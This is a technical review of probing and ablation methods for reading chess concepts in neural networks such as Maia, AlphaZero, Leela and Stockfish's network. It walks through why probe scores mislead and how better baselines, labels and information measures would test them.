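Ablation removes part of a network and measures how the output changes. Removing one attention head in block 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.9 on average, and the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the block lowered the score by no more than 0.14. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) then tested forks by pawns, whose scores hardly changed when Litman removed the first head. Removing it also raised the scores of pointless knight moves by 0.78. Litman concluded that the head evaluates knight moves in general, mainly suppressing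 pointless ones, rather than detecting forks.

Neither method can replace a probe. A researcher fits a probe's weights to a concept, so the probe can find that concept along any direction in the activations. The logit lens instead uses the weights that the policy head learned for choosing moves. A probe might detect a fork in block 2 along a direction that the policy head ignores. The logit lens would show no sign of it until a later block used this information to favor a move.

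The formulas differ too. Maia-3's policy head scores an ordinary move from square a to square b as

score(a → b) = (Q z_a) · (K z_b) / √d

Here z_a and z_b are the activations at the two squares, Q and K are fixed matrices, and d is the length of the resulting vectors. The formula multiplies the activations of one square by those of another, which a linear probe cannot do, so the logit lens may also detect combinations that a linear probe misses. The logit lens measures how much the network favours a fork, so at a low rating setting the score could be low even if the activations clearly encode the fork.

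Litman used ablation to study the effect of the rating in the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, removing each of its 128 attention heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The average depth of the heads that matter for a move is

average depth = Σ (layer × |change in score|) / Σ |change in score|

The average for forks, reported earlier, rose at each of the 18 steps. The average also rose for quiet moves, and even for blunders to which the network assigned lower probabilities at higher ratings. An increase in a move's predicted probability therefore can't explain the shift.

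The average depth can rise even when the early layers contribute as much as before. Suppose that removing a head in layer 2 changes a fork's score by 0.6, and removing one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2. The average depth is 3. If the later head's effect grows to 0.6 and the early head's stays the same, the average rises to 4. Something similar happens in Maia-3. One head in layer 2 has roughly the same effect on forks at every rating, while the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 on knight forks grow four- to eightfold.

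This fits the idea that a higher rating adds to computations that already take place at low ratings. But ablation measures effects on the move, and a probe may be able to read a concept that has no effect on the move. To find out whether forks are equally readable at 700 and 2500, a researcher would have to fit probes at both ratings.

### What Stockfish's network encodes

Most probing of engine networks has used AlphaZero and Leela. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson instead studied Stockfish 14.1, which could use either a neural network or the older hand-written formula. They compared the network and the formula on 100,000 positions from a dataset that Leela had generated.

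They fitted linear probes to the network's input and to the activations after its first hidden layer. The concepts were the terms of the hand-written formula and simpler features such as doubled pawns. Every concept scored higher after the first layer than at the input. The score for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely rose. Material scored high in every phase of the game, but king safety and threats generally scored low.

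The researchers also measured how much each term helps predict the network's and the formula's evaluations. They used Shapley values, which average the gain in r² from adding a term to each possible combination of the others. The table shows the seven terms that help most in predicting the network's evaluations.

| Term | Network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
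| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

The formula's values for all 13 terms add up to 1 because the formula is the sum of its terms. The network's values add up to about 0.75, although the paper's text gives the explained share as less than half. By either figure, a substantial part of the network's evaluation doesn't come from a weighted sum of these terms.

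As reported earlier, probe scores correlate only moderately with how much a concept matters to a network's evaluation, though the contrast between winnable and space might suggest a closer link.

King safety affects the network's evaluation less than a quarter as much as the formula's, and its probe score is low. Even so, Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network accounts for danger to the king. They inspected positions in which the network's and the formula's evaluations differed on which side had a clear advantage. The formula often overestimated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen, while the network's evaluations were more realistic. They suggest that the network evaluates king safety differently and better, which would explain the low score for Stockfish's version of the concept.

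This is plausible, but the evidence comes from looking through positions by hand. A probe for a better measure of danger to the king would test it directly. The probes also stop after the first hidden layer, so they cannot show what later layers compute.

The same inspection suggested that the network detects forks, mating attacks and upcoming pawn promotions without search. McGrath and colleagues had found similar abilities in AlphaZero and, according to Pálsson and Björnsson, attributed them to learning a policy and an evaluation together. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so a network can apparently learn to detect tactics without learning to choose moves.

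### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Maia-2's probes are about 96% accurate, while the accuracy of the searchless transformer's logistic probes for strategic themes falls to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that training a network to imitate people makes it encode more human concepts than training it to win does. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the fall similarly, arguing that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

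To attribute the fall to the training goal, we would need a network of the same design that imitates humans and whose scores stay high. Maia-2's scores hardly change from one block to the next, but it can't serve as that comparison because it has only two transformer blocks, and counting attackers and defenders is much easier than recognising an expert's theme. The studies also differ in what their probes read, how they score the probes and what they compare the scores with. A dash means the baseline has no firm source.

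| Study | Network | Labels | Probe reads | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8's terms and fixed rules | All squares | r² or chance-corrected accuracy | Raw board, untrained network |
| Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) | Stockfish 14.1 | Stockfish's terms and fixed rules | First hidden layer | Accuracy of a regression | Network's input |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Searchless transformer | Experts' themes | One of 79 tokens | Accuracy, or share of pairs ranked correctly | – |
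| Tang and colleagues | Maia-2 | Stockfish's terms and fixed rules | Final transformer output | r² or macro F1 | Activations before the rating enters |
| Jiao and colleagues | Maia-2 | 172 fixed rules | Average of eight tokens | Accuracy on balanced data | None from the raw board or an untrained network |

Even the two studies of Maia-2 are hard to compare. Both probe for a possible capture of the queen, but Tang and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the yes and no answers, on test positions they did not balance. Putting the scores on the same scale would still leave differences in labels, probe inputs and baselines.

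### A comparison that would answer the question

No published study appears to have probed a Maia network and a Leela network using the same protocol, although suitable networks exist. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues based the original Maia on AlphaZero but trained it to predict the next human move (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) describes Maia as having the same architecture as Leela.

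The original Maia is a set of nine networks of 10.3 million parameters each, trained on the games of players at different ratings from 1100 to 1900. Probing them could show whether learning from weaker players makes a network encode fewer concepts, a question that Maia-2 leaves open. If it does, probe scores should rise from the 1100 network to the 1900 network, even though all nine are the same size. Adding a Leela network of the same size and design would extend the comparison to engine play.

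Two newer networks are also closely matched. To test their design, Monroe and colleagues trained a small engine network with eight layers, a width of 256 and 4.0 million parameters. The smallest Maia-3 has the same depth and width and 4.9 million parameters. Their layers differ in some details, and only Maia-3 receives the players' ratings.

An engine network and a human-imitation network with the same design would still differ in their training goal, and usually also in their training data, since engine networks usually learn from engine games and human-imitation networks from human games. A researcher could separate the two effects by training two networks on the same human positions, one to predict the move the person played and the other to predict the moves that Leela's search prefers. This is feasible at a small scale, since Monroe and colleagues trained their small engine network on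 a single GPU in about four days.

The probes should read the same squares at every layer, with baselines from the raw board and from an untrained copy of each network. The test positions should come from both human and engine games, in case each network does better on the kind of game it was trained on. The labels should include both simple facts, such as pins, and judgements, such as Stockfish's evaluation, because the results for Maia-2 suggest that probe results may differ between the two. Matching the networks in playing strength would make little sense, since a network trained to imitate people plays worse by design.

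Probing the human-imitation network at both low and high rating settings would help explain any gap between its scores and the engine network's. Lower scores at every setting would suggest that learning from human moves makes concepts less readable, while lower scores only at low settings would support Jiao and colleagues' first hypothesis. The gap might also depend on the concept. If the two networks scored equally on pins but the engine network did better on mate threats, imitation would seem to preserve simple facts about the board while weakening concepts that require looking ahead.

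## Low scores that come from the probe, the labels or the data

A probe can score low on a concept that the network encodes well. The regularization penalty may remove weights that the probe needs, or the label may record something other than the concept. Even a good probe with good labels can score low if there are too few positions.

### A signal spread over many squares

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the first problem with the earlier example, in which each square has a number that is positive only when the player can capture an enemy queen there. The sum of the 64 numbers shows whether the player can capture a queen anywhere on the board, so the concept is linearly separable. But a probe with a strong enough sparsity penalty keeps weights only for the squares where captures are most likely, and misses captures on the other squares.

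A simplified calculation shows where the cut-off lies. Let the number for a square be exactly 1 when the player can capture a queen there, and let p be the share of training positions in which this happens. If we leave out the constant and the logistic function, the weight w for that square contributes

p(1 − w)² + λw

to the sum that the fitting minimises. The best weight is

w = 1 − λ/(2p)

if p is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues tried penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. The weaker one removes squares where the capture is possible in fewer than 0.5% of positions, and the stronger one removes those below 5%.

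Suppose the capture is possible on d8 in 10% of the training positions and on each of 40 other squares in 1%, so that half the positions have the concept. With the weaker penalty, the weight is 0.95 for d8 and 0.5 for each of the others, so the probe still responds to every capture. With the stronger penalty, the weight is 0.5 for d8 and zero for the others, so the probe finds only a fifth of the captures. Its accuracy is 60% and its chance-corrected score is 0.2, although the activations contain the complete answer. If the researcher first adds the 64 numbers and gives the sum a single weight, that weight is 0.9 even with the stronger penalty, and the probe makes no mistakes.

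AlphaZero's probes for capturing the opponent's queen scored high, so this example doesn't describe an actual failure. Pawn concepts are a more likely case. For example, the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop scores low even at its best layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty may affect pawn concepts more because there are usually more pawns than other pieces. A pawn can also stand on 48 squares, and a probe that counts pawns needs a weight for each.

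The best evidence that the penalty can hide information comes from the difference between the two players' piece counts, which is an exact weighted sum of the input. The sparse probes could predict either player's piece count at every layer, including the input, but they could predict the difference only after the network had been trained. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits how much of the input a probe can use.

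The difference is harder to read than the two counts because it needs more weights and tends to vary less. With pawns, for example, one player's count takes 48 weights of 1 and the difference takes 96 weights of 1 or −1. At a penalty strength of 0.006, the middle of the three values that the researchers tried for continuous concepts, the penalty is 0.29 for the count and 0.58 for the difference. A probe with no weights has no penalty and can predict the average, which gives a squared error equal to the variance of the concept. A player's pawns fall from eight to a few over a game, so the count might have a variance of about 3, far more than the penalty of 0.29. But the players tend to lose pawns at a similar rate. If the difference is 0 in half of the positions, 1 in a quarter and −1 in a quarter, its variance is only 0.5. The sum of error and penalty is then lower for a probe with no weights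 than for the exact formula, and the best probe is a compromise between the two.

The penalty may therefore explain some of the low pawn scores, but no one appears to have refitted AlphaZero's pawn probes with a weaker penalty. Hammersborg and Strümke could read doubled pawns in Leela's early layers. They tried a penalty of 0.001, a tenth of the weakest that McGrath and colleagues used for yes/no concepts. Their result fits this explanation, but they studied a different network and a simpler concept.

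### Labels that contain an opinion

Probes for Stockfish's threats term score fairly low in AlphaZero, even though probes for specific threats, such as capturing the queen or giving mate, score high. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the information about threats may be too spread out for a sparse probe to capture, or that AlphaZero may evaluate threats differently than Stockfish does.

A difference in values lowers the score when the network has already added up the attacks using its own values and kept only the total. Suppose the threats term gives 1 point for an attack on a knight and 3 points for an attack on a rook, while the network uses 3 for the knight and 1 for the rook. If the two attacks are independent and equally common, the two totals have a correlation of 0.6. The highest possible r² is then 0.36, although the network detected every attack. If a layer instead has a separate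 activation for each attack, the probe can learn the weights 1 and 3, whatever values the network uses later, so the difference doesn't lower the score.

A probe's largest errors can reveal this kind of disagreement. In McGrath and colleagues' analysis of extreme errors, described earlier, White could take Black's queen in all 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score favoured White more than Stockfish did. Even if White could take the queen in half of all positions, 12 randomly chosen positions would all allow it only about once in 4,000 tries, and the real share is surely much lower than half.

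The researchers also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cut-off for an extreme error. They then mapped the activations with t-SNE, which places positions with similar activations close together. The outliers formed clusters, while many other groups of positions with extreme evaluations contained no outliers. This suggests that the errors come from a particular kind of position and are not just noise.

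The analysis covers only about 15 of 30,000 test positions, so it can't account for all of the probe's errors. A researcher could refit the probe using only quiet positions, in which no capture is pending. A much higher score would mean that unfinished exchanges had caused a large part of the error. Some concepts follow an objective rule, such as whether both players' rooks contest an open file, so errors on them can't come from a difference of opinion. McGrath and colleagues think these errors very likely come from noise, missing information or the sparsity penalty.

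Labels can also be faulty because they have the same value in every position. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, fitted concept vectors for Stockfish's terms in the last layers of AlphaZero. For each term, they counted the 5% of positions with the highest values as having the concept and the rest as lacking it. The score is the share of pairs that the vector ranks correctly. Six of their concepts are the endgame values of the space and queen terms, for White, for Black and for the difference between them. All six score 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the four layers tested. Most likely, each of these values is the same in every position, which would make the top 5% an arbitrary selection and leave nothing for a probe to find.

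In this study, the threats term's middlegame values for White and for Black also both score 1.0 in layer 19, but the difference between them scores 0.4. If weighted sums could predict both values accurately, subtracting one sum from the other would predict the difference. The perfect scores may therefore come from something simpler, such as the number of pieces on the board, which probably affects both players' threats and would largely cancel out in the difference.

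Another possibility is that the labels took White's point of view while AlphaZero's input took that of the side to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that, in the board game Othello, labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to about 99%.

### Expert themes in the searchless transformer

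Lomasov and colleagues use low scores to argue for a much bolder conclusion, that the searchless transformer represents human concepts in its early layers and moves away from them in the later layers, which produce its strong play. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 270-million-parameter version for six strategic themes, using two kinds of linear probe (concept vectors and logistic probes) and a small neural network. Only the small network reads all 79 tokens.

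The researchers tested the probes on standard positions and on Chess960, where memorised openings are useless. The table shows the accuracy of each kind of probe, averaged over the six themes.

| Probe | Fitted and tested on standard positions | Fitted on standard, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on both | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
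| Logistic probe | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

As reported earlier, accuracy fell with depth, from as much as 85% to 50–65% in layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues also report that accuracy is 10–20% lower on Chess960. However, in their detailed results, the drops between the first two tests range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four of the 18 exceed 10 points.

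There is a good case for their interpretation. The positions, the labels and the number of activations are the same at every layer, so a consistent fall with depth must come from the activations. The fall appears with all three kinds of probe, and some of Stockfish's terms also become harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers. It also makes sense that a network trained only to estimate winning chances would stop representing a theme once it had estimated the move's value. The Chess960 results also support the interpretation. Control of the centre involves the same squares however the pieces start, yet the probes for it also do worse on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and hasn't learned the general principle.

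The main difficulty is the small number of examples. The test suite has only 100 positions per theme, as the Lichess blogger jomega notes in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*. Five-fold cross-validation leaves 80 for fitting a probe with 1,024 weights. By Cover's result, a probe of this size could fit almost any labels perfectly, even on all 1,500 positions in the suite. The Maia-2 probes of Jiao and colleagues were the same size but had as many as 3,500 positive examples each.

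We can estimate what this shortage costs. Suppose the activations vary equally in all d directions, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept shifts their average by a distance D. The researcher has n examples with the concept and n without it, and uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. The accuracy on new positions is then about

Φ( (D²/2) / √(D² + 2d/n) )

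where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The term 2d/n comes from errors in the weights, which get worse with more activations and better with more examples. For 1,024 activations, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Examples of each class | Distance of 3 | Distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 93% | 84% |
| 3,500 | 93% | 82% |
| 80 | 78% | 64% |
| 32 | 70% | 60% |

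With 80 examples, a probe that could reach 93% accuracy with plenty of data scores only 78%, close to the average for the logistic probes. If the distance falls from 3 to 2 in later layers, the score drops to 64%, near the top of the range for layer 15, though the probe would still reach 84% with plenty of data. The themes may therefore become harder to read with depth, but by less than the fall in the published scores. This model probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using so few examples, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the sparsity penalty helps if only a few activations carry the concept. Refitting the probes with 20, 40 and 80 examples would show whether the scores are still rising.

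The shortage is worse for Chess960, which has 40 positions per theme, 32 of them for fitting. Lomasov and colleagues found it counterintuitive that probes fitted on Chess960 positions were often less accurate on Chess960 than probes fitted on standard positions. They suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network. But the smaller sample could explain the logistic probes' average loss of 4 points, since having 32 examples instead of 80 lowers accuracy by 4 to 8 points in the simple model. Sample size doesn't explain why the neural network probe did better when fitted on Chess960.

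Probe scores are lower on Chess960 than on standard positions for all six themes, which is too consistent to be only chance. The drop may still be due more to the probes than to the network. A probe fitted to standard positions can rely on cues that are common in them. Different experts also chose the Chess960 positions, perhaps by slightly different criteria.

These networks also appear to do more than recall memorised positions. Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another chess transformer with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and played well in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960 it adapted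 its strategy somewhat but was weaker than engines that search.

### A label that describes the move

The themes are another problem, because a theme label can describe the best move at least as much as the position. According to Swaminathan's *STS (v12.0)* (2010), the plan in the centre-control positions he compiled with Dann Corbit is to post a piece in the centre, usually a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and the set includes no pawn moves.

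The linear probes of Lomasov and colleagues read the token for the network's highest-rated move, so they may recognise a theme such as a pawn advance from the move alone. This could also explain why their accuracy falls with depth. In an early layer, the token may still closely resemble the move. By the end, the network has to use it to predict the chance of winning, as one of 128 ranges. Layer 15 is at or near the end, because the network has 16 layers by Ruoss and colleagues' count and 18 by Lomasov and colleagues'. The chance of winning probably reveals little about the theme, because the compilers of the Strategic Test Suite, according to its website, kept only plans that clearly improve the evaluation. Accuracy could therefore start high and fall with depth even if the network never represented any of the themes.

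Baselines would help test this, but Lomasov and colleagues report none from the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. The most useful baseline would be a probe that sees only the move. A researcher could also keep the position fixed and give the network a different legal move. If the probe's output changes, it depends on the move and not just the position. The pin study described earlier included all three missing baselines, and it shows that the same network linearly encodes at least one human concept, though a simpler one than an expert theme.

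The neural network's low scores are a clear case of a faulty probe. It computes

S(R) = σ(v₂·ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

Here R contains the activations of all 79 tokens, v₁ has one weight per token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula combines the tokens into one list of 1,024 numbers and then applies a logistic probe with weights v₂. It can be made equivalent to the ordinary logistic probe by setting v₁ to zero for every token except the move and choosing constants b₁ large enough that no number is negative.

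The best neural probe should therefore be at least as accurate as the best logistic one, but on standard positions it was 14 points less accurate on average. Since the information was available, the gap must come from how the probe was fitted. The neural probe has about twice as many parameters to learn from the same few positions, and the penalty discourages the large constants it would need to copy the logistic probe. Lomasov and colleagues instead interpret the low scores as a sign that the full sequence is organised in an increasingly alien way.

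### The same themes in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for 14 of the same test suite's 15 themes in AlphaZero, again with 100 positions each, and got much higher scores. The scores were 0.92 in the last block of the network, 0.92 in two layers of the value head and 0.90 in the policy head. Among individual themes, knight outposts and open files each scored 1.0 in the last block.

However, these scores answer a different question, because Schut and colleagues did not compare positions that had a theme with positions that lacked it. They ran AlphaZero's search on each position and took the line of play it preferred, along with a clearly worse line. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies

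v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t)

at each of the first five steps t, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. The score is the share of these comparisons that also hold for test positions.

Both lines start from the same position, and the worse one has a lower value by design. A vector that tracked AlphaZero's evaluation would therefore pass most of the comparisons, whatever the theme. Layers next to the value head should contain such a vector, so a high score doesn't show that AlphaZero distinguishes a knight outpost from an open file. A researcher could check by applying the vector for knight outposts to the lines for open files. If it ranked them equally well, it would be measuring good play in general.

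When Schut and colleagues shifted AlphaZero's activations along a theme's vector, its policy head solved more of that theme's puzzles, especially when the vector had a high test score. The vectors therefore capture something useful, but it may be good play in general rather than the specific theme.

Their method also needed only 10 to 25 examples to come close to its final scores, although the last block has 16,384 activations. A strong evaluation signal could explain this, but so could the use of pairs. Two positions a few moves from the same starting point share most of their pieces, so many irrelevant differences cancel out.

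A simpler experiment in the same study used pairs of positions to find a vector for the presence of a piece. The researchers took positions with the piece and removed it to create the negative examples. The vectors scored 0.99 in the last block, and 10 examples were often enough to come close to that. The presence of a piece is an easy concept, but the same approach could help with expert themes such as the knight outpost. A researcher could move one enemy pawn to a square from which it can drive the knight away. The two positions would then differ in little besides the outpost, so a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the type of position or the candidate move.

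The table lists signs that a low score, or a fall in scores, has a cause outside the network.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is too strong for a spread-out signal | The score rises with a weaker penalty, or the probe misses the concept mainly on unusual squares | Use a weaker or squared penalty, or share weights across squares |
| The label contains an engine's opinion | Probes for the underlying facts score high, or the largest errors have a feature in common | Probe for each fact separately, and use quiet positions |
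| The label never varies | Unrelated concepts have identical scores | Check how the label's values are distributed |
| The label has the wrong point of view | The score is much higher when only one side is to move | Convert labels to the side to move |
| The label describes the best move | The move alone predicts the label, or the probe's answer changes with the candidate move | Compare with a probe that sees only the move, and relabel by features of the position |
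| There are too few positions | The probe fits its training data almost perfectly, and its test score is still rising as positions are added | Add positions or use matched pairs |
| The probe reads the wrong token | Probes on other tokens score higher | Probe every token |
| A flexible probe is poorly fitted | It scores below a simpler probe that it could copy | Start the fitting from the simpler probe's weights |
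| Training and test positions differ in kind | The score falls only on the new kind of position | Fit and test on each kind, with equal numbers of examples |

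## Telling non-linear encoding from absence

Once a researcher has ruled out faults in the probe, the labels and the data, two explanations for a low linear score remain. The layer may have lost the information about the concept, or it may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A more flexible probe can help decide between them, but its successes are harder to interpret than a linear probe's.

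### Opposite-coloured bishops

A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. If each side has one bishop and they are on opposite colours, neither can capture the other, and endgames with such bishops are drawn unusually often. Pálsson and Björnsson include opposite-coloured bishops as a concept in their experiments on Stockfish. In ordinary positions, a probe could get part of its score by counting bishops, because many negative examples have a side with two bishops or none. The example here therefore uses only positions in which each side has exactly one bishop.

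Let x be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let y be the same for Black's bishop. A linear probe can read x from the raw board by giving a weight of 1 to a white bishop on each of the 32 light squares, and can read y the same way. The concept of opposite-colored bishops holds when x and y differ, a rule called exclusive-or.

No linear probe on x and y can always be right because, as in the earlier example of the rook and the queen, its totals for the two matching colour combinations have the same sum as its totals for the two mixed ones. The best linear probe gets three of the four combinations right. For example, the rule "yes if at least one bishop is on a light square" fails only when both are. If the four combinations are equally common, its accuracy is 75% and its chance-corrected score is 0.5.

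Training a logistic probe won't produce even this line. With zero weights, the probe gives every position a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per position. A probe that gets three cases right might have a total of 1 for each mixed combination and −1 for dark–dark, but its total for light–light must then be 3. The loss is 0.31 for each correct case and 3.05 for the mistake, an average of 1.00. The loss keeps falling as the weights shrink to zero, so the best fit is a probe that scores at chance. Squared error gives the same result. A probe that outputs probabilities close to 0 or 1 and gets three cases right has an average error of 0.25, the same as a probe that always outputs 0.5, so any penalty on the weights makes zero weights the better fit.

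Real positions rarely divide so evenly. If one combination made up only 10% of them, a line could reach 90% accuracy by classifying all the others correctly. A linear probe can therefore score fairly high even when the concept is encoded as an exclusive-or.

A neural network with one hidden layer of two units solves the problem completely. The units compute

h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(y − x)

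and the probe answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is above zero.

| White's bishop | Black's bishop | h₁ | h₂ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| Light | Dark | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Dark | Light | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Light | Light | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |

The same small network also gets every case right on the raw board, because x and y are weighted sums of the board. So its success at a later layer is weak evidence about what the chess network has computed. The next table shows the accuracy of each probe on four hypothetical layers.

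| What the layer contains | Logistic probe | Best line | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of White's bishop only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both colours, in separate activations | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| One activation equal to x − y | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Both colours, and one activation for whether they differ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An engine network might represent the colour of each bishop's square, because it affects where the pawns should go, without comparing the two colours. The neural probe would still score 100%, because it would compare them itself.

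The layer that contains only x − y is a better example of non-linear encoding. This difference determines whether the bishops' colours differ, but not which colour they share when they match. A probe for the colour of White's bishop would therefore be at most 75% accurate there, compared with 100% on a layer that contains both colours. Probing for a concept's inputs can thus show whether a layer still stores them separately or has already combined them.

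### Information that a given probe can use

Mutual information can't distinguish a layer that only preserves both colours from one that also compares them. Both contain one full bit about the concept. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that can, the predictive V-information that came up earlier for AlphaZero. They start by fixing a family V of predictors, such as all logistic probes. The uncertainty about a concept C that remains when a predictor from V reads the activations Z is

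H_V(C | Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](c) over all predictors f in V

Here f[z](c) is the probability that f gives the correct label. H_V(C | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see no activations, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C | ∅) − H_V(C | Z)

The family must include predictors that ignore the activations, so the difference is never negative.

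For the bishops, the uncertainty without activations is 1 bit. On a layer with the two colours in separate activations, the best logistic probe still leaves 1 bit, so the usable information for logistic probes is zero. A neural probe can bring the remaining uncertainty as close to zero as we like, so the usable information for neural probes is 1 bit. If a later layer compares the colours, the usable information for logistic probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the mutual information stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about low scores, that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

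Usable information also takes a probe's confidence into account, which accuracy ignores. Two probes can both be 90% accurate on balanced labels and still differ in usable information. If one gives every answer a probability of 0.9, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and 0.53 bits are usable. If the other is certain and correct in 80% of positions and guesses in the rest, giving each label a probability of 0.5, 0.8 bits are usable.

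A conditional version helps with the question of who did the combining. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as a way to factor out chosen attributes. If W stands for features that the researcher already has, the information that the activations add is

H_V(C | W) − H_V(C | W, Z)

Suppose a probe is given the colours of the two bishops, along with a layer's activations, and must predict whether the colours differ. No layer adds information for a neural probe, because it can work out the answer from the colours alone. For a logistic probe, a layer adds 1 bit if it has an activation for whether the colours differ, and nothing if it only preserves the colours. A neural probe's perfect score on the second kind of layer therefore shows only that the layer preserves the colours.

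These quantities describe the best probe in a family, and researchers must estimate them from a limited number of positions. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that number, and that their bound on the error is looser for richer families. A neural probe therefore needs more positions than a linear one before its score is informative about the layer.

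### How much work the probe has to do

Probes on two layers can reach the same final accuracy even if one needs far more training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because she needs few bits for a label to which the probe gives high probability. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits used to send it.

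Voita and Titov offer two ways to count this cost. The variational code includes the cost of describing the probe's weights, with a discount for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without compression, and both people fit the same probe to it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they refit it on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, the length for K possible labels is

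L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ positions.

For example, sending 10,000 yes/no labels takes 10,000 bits without a probe. Suppose that a probe on one layer, after training on the first 1,000 positions, reduces this to 0.2 bits per label. The message then takes 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.2 = 2,800 bits. If a probe on another layer is useless until it has trained on 5,000 positions and then does equally well, the message takes 5,000 + 5,000 × 0.2 = 6,000 bits. Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the concept is much easier to extract from the first layer.

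Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has a random part-of-speech tag. Their probe had two hidden layers. The table gives the online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
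| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. On layer 1, the accuracies are within 6 points of each other, while the code lengths differ by a factor of five. The variational code gives similar results, with 85 thousand bits for the real tags and 470 thousand for the random ones on layer 1.

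For a chess concept, a researcher could compare the description length given a layer's activations with the length given the raw board. A much shorter length from the layer would suggest that the network has computed part of the concept. Without that comparison, description length can mislead in the same way as accuracy. If a layer cleanly encodes each bishop's colour in its own activation, a small neural probe quickly learns the exclusive-or of the two colours, and the description length is short even if the network never compares them.

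### A bottleneck with a known answer

When a linear probe fails to find a concept in a real chess network, we rarely know whether the concept is present. Pálsson and Björnsson created a case where we do know by training an autoencoder on chess boards. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the input has 768 numbers, one for each type and colour of piece on each square. The next five layers have 1,024, 64, 32, 64 and 1,024 numbers, and the last layer reproduces the original 768. The network computes the rebuilt board entirely from the 32 numbers in the middle layer, so any concept that a probe can read from the rebuilt board must also be present in those 32 numbers.

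The researchers tested two simple concepts throughout training: whether White has a queen, and whether a white queen is on its starting square, d1. In the input, a single number encodes whether a white queen is on d1. They fitted a linear probe and a neural probe with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units.

At the bottleneck, the linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then fell for both concepts, while accuracy on the rebuilt board was still rising or had reached 100%. Someone looking only at the linear scores at the bottleneck would have wrongly concluded that the autoencoder was losing information. The neural probe followed the true trend much more closely. By the end of training, the autoencoder rebuilt its input with 99.73% accuracy.

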